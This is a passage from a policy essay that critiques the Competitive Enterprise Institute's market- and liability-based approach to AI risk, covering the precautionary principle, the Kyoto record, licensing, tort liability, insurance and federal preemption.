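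Some examples favor precaution. Prospect's *Over-precautionary tales* describes a European Environment Agency collection of 14 case histories, including asbestos, where governments ignored well-founded early warnings about lung damage, with devastating results. The damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer came as a complete surprise, which fits Smith's view that people can't know in advance which disaster to prepare for. Neither list of anecdotes shows how often caution is right.

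Much depends on which version of the precautionary principle is meant. Smith described it as the belief that any change that might create any risk should be stopped. The governments that met in Rio de Janeiro in 1992 adopted a milder version. They declared, as quoted in *Precautions & nature*, that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. That version already takes costs into account. Conko concedes that the principle's plain wording is harmless and says he objects to how officials use it.

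Conko's alternative became harder for regulators to meet. In 2000 he wanted them to give evidence of a product's new risks the same weight as evidence that it reduces old ones. Conko (2011), in *Reject the Precautionary Principle, a Threat to Technological Progress*, wanted them, where possible, to show "clear and convincing evidence" of net harm before keeping a product off the market. Under that rule, a product that was probably harmful could stay on sale because the proof wasn't strong enough. This may be tolerable for a crop that farmers can stop planting. Conko also suggested that wary shoppers buy organic food, but people couldn't avoid an AI catastrophe by choosing a different product.

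Broughel makes an exception for harms that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, such as those from software that makes dangerous pathogens easy to produce. This exception requires more prevention than he seems to notice. Somebody has to find out what a model can do before its developer releases it, because it may be too late to restrict the model afterwards, especially if anyone can download a copy. Required testing before release is a preventive rule, though a much lighter one than a ban or a pause.

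Broughel cites the law professor Cass Sunstein to support the claim that the precautionary principle is incoherent. Sunstein argues in *Paralyzing Principle* that a government trying to be cautious about everything would have to forbid every possible step, including doing nothing. But in the same article he writes that it makes sense to spend money to prevent "a small chance of complete disaster", as governments do against terrorism. He later defended this view in his book *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), arguing that when officials can't put probabilities on a catastrophe, they may sometimes be right to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Most people who worry about extinction from AI are asking for something closer to Sunstein's exception, which covers quite unlikely harms, than to Broughel's, which requires a harm to be fairly likely.

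A policy can combine precaution with resilience. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that extreme risks shouldn't dominate the debate about AI, but it endorses the precautionary principle and calls for institutions that both reduce today's harms and prepare society for new ones. Those institutions would build resilience from the top down, an approach that doesn't fit easily into either of Broughel's two categories.

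### The Kyoto record

Broughel ends his discussion of the framework with the example of the Kyoto Protocol. He writes that America never joined the treaty but ended up "meeting roughly what would have been its emissions targets" without many of the treaty's interventions. If that were true, it would be a good argument for resilience.

The United States missed its Kyoto target. That target was 7% below the 1990 level, according to *Kyoto Protocol*, a list of targets from the UN climate convention (UNFCCC). Countries had to meet their targets on average over 2008 to 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2007), and the limits covered greenhouse gases measured in carbon dioxide equivalents, not just carbon dioxide (IPCC, 2007). The *Executive Summary* (2014) of the EPA's official inventory gives American emissions of 6,233 million tonnes in 1990, which makes the target about 5,797 million. Emissions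 averaged 6,787 million tonnes from 2008 to 2012, which is 8.9% above the 1990 level and 17% above the target.

The claim is false by any reasonable count. Emissions in 2012, the lowest of the five years, were still 4.7% higher than in 1990. Average emissions of carbon dioxide alone were about 10% higher, and subtracting the carbon that forests and land absorbed still leaves an increase of 7.6%. Broughel's source is a post on the blog Watts Up With That?, which Complete Colorado's *U.S. meets greenie targets without signing Kyoto Treaty* (2013) summarised as saying that America was the only country to have met the Kyoto standard for carbon dioxide. Findings by Shishlov and colleagues also contradict that, since 27 of the 36 full participants met their targets without needing credits.

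A more modest version of Broughel's point, that markets can cut emissions without a treaty, holds up. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Greenhouse Gas Emissions* found that by 2012 emissions had fallen about 10% below their 2005 level, and the EPA attributed part of that year's drop to cheap natural gas replacing other fuels in power stations. In this case, though, markets cut emissions by less than the treaty would have required.

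The climate comparison also invites the objection that demands for more proof can become a way of never acting, which Broughel doesn't face squarely. Tobacco companies made "More research is needed" a corporate mantra after 1953, as Kayser-Bril (2026) recounts in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. He accuses the AI industry of the reverse tactic of talking up future dangers. When President Bush abandoned Kyoto in 2001, he too said more research was needed, according to Earthguide's *Kyoto and Den Haag*, though he also cited a weak economy and energy shortages. CEI had helped make the case for waiting. Smith set a standard that hardly any insurance policy could meet when he told Congress that advocates of a treaty had to be right about a whole chain of claims, including that cutting energy use was the "sure and certain" way to reduce warming.

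*Rules for Robots* comes closest to an answer when it says that scientists now tend to agree the planet is warming, but that "it was not that long ago that this was unclear". Smith's testimony only partly supports this. He told Congress in 1997 that most scientists believed there had been a real, though slight, increase in temperature. But he also questioned the record, arguing that the growth of cities had pushed many readings upward and that satellites, which he trusted more, showed no recent warming. He disputed the cause and the likely harm too.

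Smith's better answer was that waiting would do little harm. He cited a study suggesting that a delay of about ten years would make little difference to temperatures in the late 21st century, and he argued that a treaty without limits on developing countries would achieve little anyway. Whatever its merits for the climate, this defence depends on the danger building slowly enough for governments to change their minds. Broughel himself writes that with an existential risk from AGI, society may have only one chance to get its policy right.

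## Markets, courts and limits on government in place of preventive rules

CEI's writers believe most preventive rules are unnecessary because other pressures already push AI companies to be careful. A company whose model fails loses customers to its rivals. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI. Business customers can write safety terms into contracts, insurers can charge reckless firms more, and people who get hurt can sue. None of this requires a new agency or agreement on how dangerous AI is. But almost all of these pressures rely on companies expecting losses if something goes wrong, so they weaken when the harm is larger than anything the company could lose.

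### Relying on what already exists

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) set out part of this programme in *Free to Prosper* (2025), its agenda for Congress. CEI wants new AI rules only where existing law has demonstrably fallen short, and it would often leave threats from bad actors to the national security agencies. It also asks Congress to praise the ethical guidelines that AI companies have adopted, but not to make such guidelines compulsory. The agenda doesn't mention liability.

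CEI would also make it easier for rivals to cooperate. In December 2024 the federal antitrust agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on which joint projects between competitors were likely to be legal. In *CEI comments on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*, Reinauer and Melugin asked the agencies to consider new guidelines that would cover AI, including its safety and security. The suggestion is useful because labs that want to share safety tests may otherwise worry about an antitrust case.

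CEI's writers say little about how liability would work. In 2024 Crews drafted a model bill that would ban federal funding of private AI projects and limit the government's own use of AI. In his summary for CEI, *This model AI legislation would regulate government instead of the private sector*, he gave liability half a sentence. He wrote that private AI is "subject to liability and lawsuit", so government AI is arguably the more urgent worry. Two years later, in *Welcome to the Machine*, he gave insurance and contracts one sentence, complaining that OpenAI had mentioned private insurance only in passing. He didn't explain who should be liable for what, or how an insurer would price the risk.

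Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has made the argument more fully. Reason reported that his list of remedies courts can already apply to AI includes product liability, negligence, failure to warn and breach of warranty. He argues that judges adapt these doctrines as technology changes. He also told a House committee that existing laws and court-based standards could deal with AI's harms, and argued for a moratorium on state AI rules.

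### The case against licences

CEI is much more specific about what it opposes. *Free to Prosper* asks Congress to resist licences and any other mandatory approval of AI models, arguing that these requirements would most burden startups, open-source developers and smaller companies.

The argument about small firms depends on fixed costs. Suppose a licence costs $5 million in tests, paperwork and lawyers. That would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion a year, but half of revenue for a startup with $10 million. People who publish open-source models may earn nothing from them, and they can't report to a regulator on what strangers do with the copies.

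Regulatory capture, in which firms use a regulator to serve their own interests, could make this worse. Large companies can afford to lobby an agency, lend it experts and help write tests that suit their own products. Crews similarly objects to the grants and partnerships that OpenAI favours, which he considers inherently selective and prone to capture.

These are good objections to a licence for all AI. They are weaker against one that covers only the few companies able to train the most powerful models, because a startup building on somebody else's model wouldn't need it. Limiting the licence to those companies doesn't prevent regulatory capture, though, and might encourage it, since an agency that oversees five companies will depend on them for information and staff.

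Liability deters small firms least, because a startup worth $10 million can lose only $10 million, however much damage it does. Small firms are also the developers CEI most wants to spare from licensing.

### "Misalignment by design"

OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, called for a public wealth fund, expanded benefits for displaced workers, and the use of government research money and "targeted regulation" to steer AI. In *Welcome to the Machine*, his reply, Crews says the main danger is the deliberate fusion of government power with private business. He calls this "misalignment by design", borrowing the word "misalignment" from AI researchers.

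Crews argues that federal agencies already buy, fund and deploy AI, and shield some of their contractors from liability, which changes what those firms build and which risks they take. OpenAI thinks market forces alone aren't enough. Crews replies that the government has displaced those forces, and that more subsidies, standards boards and partnerships would displace them further. He adds that the new arrangements would outlast the people who designed them, so a later administration could use them for censorship or surveillance.

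Crews would therefore constrain the government first. He would forbid it to subsidise private AI or direct its use, prohibit AI in warrantless surveillance, have agencies use less AI, and limit their promises to cover contractors' losses. That last proposal should appeal to many safety advocates, because a contractor who won't have to pay for an accident has less reason to prevent one. He is also right that governments can do great harm with AI, and that competition does little to restrain an army or a police force.

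But limits on government do little about a private lab that loses control of its model. The containment failures disclosed after Crews wrote all happened at private companies. He could answer that federal money and contracts have shaped the whole industry, but he would still have to show how they caused those failures.

Crews's example of regulation making a system fragile is the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which caused fuel shortages on the East Coast in May 2021. He blames regulators who kept communications, airspace and electricity apart, and cites the pipeline as a single point of failure. Mandatory cybersecurity rules can't have been the cause, because pipelines had none until the Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security, issued its first binding directive about three weeks after the attack. Before the attack, the agency relied on voluntary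 guidelines. The hackers got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. Crews could argue that other regulation made it too hard to build a second pipeline, but he doesn't. The attack is at least as good an example of what can happen when a company sets its own security standards.

Crews also leaves less room for prevention than Broughel, who would consider bans or strict licensing for a proven existential risk. *Welcome to the Machine* contains no such exception. Crews rejects rigid industry-wide standards and warns against expanding the role of federal technical bodies. Broughel's exception requires someone to test a dangerous model and recognise the danger, and Crews's approach would leave the government less able to do so.

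### Federal AI policy in 2025 and 2026

CEI has likewise welcomed the Trump administration's deregulation while distrusting the policies that come with it. When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Melugin called it "a mixed bag" in CEI's *CEI experts react to White House AI Action Plan*. She liked its resistance to state regulation but thought it put too much faith in the government's ability to predict and fund the right things. Crews objected to export subsidies and to bigger roles for the Department of Homeland Security and the federal standards agency. In *Trump's AI Action Plan*, he called for "a national pause" on subsidies, central frameworks and the government's use of AI. He also wrote that expensive "safety" regulations make people less safe because they derail competition.

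In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws and tying some federal money to states' compliance. Crews approved of overriding the states, but in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump's AI order* he complained that the order federalised AI more than it deregulated it. He wrote that the best federal law would specify that "for the most part, the federal government cannot regulate AI". The next month Melugin signed a coalition letter for CEI, published by Americans for Prosperity (2026), urging Congress to temporarily override certain state AI laws.

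The White House issued another executive order on AI on 1 June 2026 (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Crews said the order "correctly rejects formal licensing and preclearance of AI models". But he disliked its hints that officials would pick "trusted partners" and help coordinate the release of new models, and he warned that voluntary cooperation could become "an unofficial system of AI governance".

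Some critics on the left think that has now happened. In early August the administration reportedly finalised a voluntary framework for the most advanced models and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary in name only. If that is right, Crews praised the order for rejecting something the administration introduced informally two months later.

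The frontier AI bills now before Congress go further than Crews would. One of them, announced in July in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), would create a national, risk-based framework for developing and deploying the most advanced AI. Crews wrote in his December article, which predates the bill, that anything beyond overriding inappropriate state rules was "a recipe for centralization and cartelization". By that standard he would have to oppose the bill.

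### When lawsuits control risk badly

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the classic account of when liability works less well than regulation. In his account, this depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault can pay for the harm, whether victims are likely to sue, and what each system costs to run.

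The best argument for liability in AI is that a lab understands its models better than an outside agency does, and liability gives it a reason to use that understanding. A contributor to the Institute for Law & AI adds that, under liability, society doesn't have to settle in advance how large the risks are.

The running costs are harder to compare. Courts act only when somebody sues, while a regulator has to supervise careful and careless firms alike. But Reason cites a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that the American tort system, which handles claims for wrongful harm, cost $443 billion in 2020, or 2.1% of GDP. Reason sets this against CEI's estimate that federal regulation costs 8% of GDP. The comparison does little to show which system would handle AI better, because the two totals cover different ranges of activity, the tort figure includes compensation paid to victims, and neither total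 subtracts the harm prevented.

Victims may also fail to sue, or may sue and lose. A hospital shut down by hackers may never learn which model wrote the malicious code. Even if it does, the developer may have a good defence. *Where We Are Headed Part II*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that American law has repeatedly eliminated or severely limited the liability of companies that provide basic technologies for misuse by their users. Those companies can still be liable for their own misconduct.

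The inability to pay is the most serious problem for catastrophic risks. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and that a $5 billion precaution would remove the risk:

- **Expected harm:** 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion.
- **Expected liability:** 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion at most, because the firm can't pay more than it is worth.
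- **Cost of the precaution:** $5 billion.

The precaution would save society an expected $5 billion after its cost, but the firm would spend $5 billion to avoid an expected loss of $1 billion. If the firm cares only about money, it releases the model as it is. It would make the same choice even if the courts worked perfectly, with a quick trial and a judgment for the full trillion.

Extinction is the extreme case, since no court could compensate anyone afterwards. The firm's owners and staff would die too, which gives them a strong reason to be careful, but they would bear only a tiny share of the total loss.

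### Making liability stronger

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, accepts that ordinary liability is too weak for such risks and wants to strengthen it. Three other writers had argued in Lawfare that tort law already applies to frontier AI developers but should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argued instead that liability directly addresses the core problem.

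He favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. The usual negligence rule requires victims to prove carelessness, which is difficult when nobody knows what reasonable care looks like for a new kind of system. He also wants courts to award punitive damages, on top of compensation, after smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while the company still exists and has money.

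In the example, the firm escapes $9 billion of the $10 billion in expected harm. Suppose the same flaw also has a 20% chance of causing only a minor accident. Punitive damages of $45 billion after that accident would add the missing $9 billion to the firm's expected costs, and the firm would pay for the precaution. But if the chance of a minor accident were only 3%, the firm would refuse even if the court took everything it owned, because its expected liability would rise from $1 billion to $4 billion, still less than the precaution costs. Weil's proposal therefore depends, like Broughel's advice to wait, on small failures coming before large ones.

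The $45 billion punitive award would also face a constitutional obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If the minor accident did $100 million of damage, the award would be 450 times the compensation.

### Insurance and private oversight

Compulsory insurance could help by increasing the amount that victims can collect. In the example, the expected liability would exceed the cost of the precaution only if the firm and its insurers could together pay more than $500 billion. No single insurer could promise close to that much. The insurer would also have to check whether the firm had taken the precaution and lower the premium if it had.

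Insurers can't yet do this for AI. They can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers mostly priced the risk without making their customers reduce it. Several large insurers have sought permission to exclude AI from their policies altogether.

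Researchers disagree about whether this can change. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will price AI risks in a way that makes firms safer. In a reply to them, a contributor to the Institute for Law & AI sees considerable room for insurers to reduce harm, but only if many conditions are met. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists a firm's inability to pay what it owes among the distortions that affect whether insurance makes people safer. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a firm that expects no lawsuits has little reason to insure against them. CEI therefore can't count insurance as a separate safeguard if the liability behind it is weak.

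*The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the AI policy group ARI, describes a different approach, private governance, in which companies get immunity from lawsuits if they accept outside audits and disclose how they work. The audits and disclosures could reveal dangers before anyone gets hurt, which liability alone can't guarantee. But immunity would remove the threat of lawsuits, which Crews cites as the check on private AI. The report also describes a third model, in which a fund compensates victims without requiring proof of fault.

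### A quarrel over the courts

Writers who prefer markets to regulators don't all trust judges. R Street, where Thierer works, has also published a warning that overzealous litigation could destroy much of AI's benefit and that the American tort system has gone wrong. It recommends competitive markets with informed consumers and low barriers to entry. In contrast, Carroll (2026), in *The Hammurabi solution to AI*, a column for the conservative Washington Examiner, wants strict liability for the harm AI systems cause.

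CEI's trust in the courts has limits. On 21 October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reported that jurors had found 43,899,720 wilful violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act. At up to $5,000 each, the penalty could have reached $219 billion. The judge's figure works out at about $570 per violation. Meta expects to win on appeal, according to *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (The Dispute Index, 2026).

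Reinauer criticised the ruling two weeks later in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *New Mexico’s infinite money glitch* (2026), subtitled "Cashing in on the First Amendment". Inserra (2026) argued in the Cato Institute's *Your Speech Will Pay for New Mexico’s $25 Billion Meta Penalty* that platforms would respond by promising less moderation and removing more of users' posts.

CEI can oppose this penalty and still support common-law liability. Common-law damages depend on the harm proved and go to the victim. In New Mexico, a statute set the maximum penalty per violation, and the state collects the money. The case is more awkward for CEI's reliance on existing statutes. The Unfair Practices Act is the kind of general law against deception that CEI says already covers many abuses of AI, and a state could use it against an AI company that exaggerated the safety of its models.

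CEI's campaign against state AI laws could also limit the liability it relies on, because most American tort law is state law. The coalition letter that Melugin signed, also published as R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), targets state laws "specific to artificial intelligence". An ordinary negligence claim isn't specific to AI, so it should survive a federal law with that wording. But a state law that made AI developers strictly liable for catastrophes, as Weil would like, could be among the first that Congress overrides.
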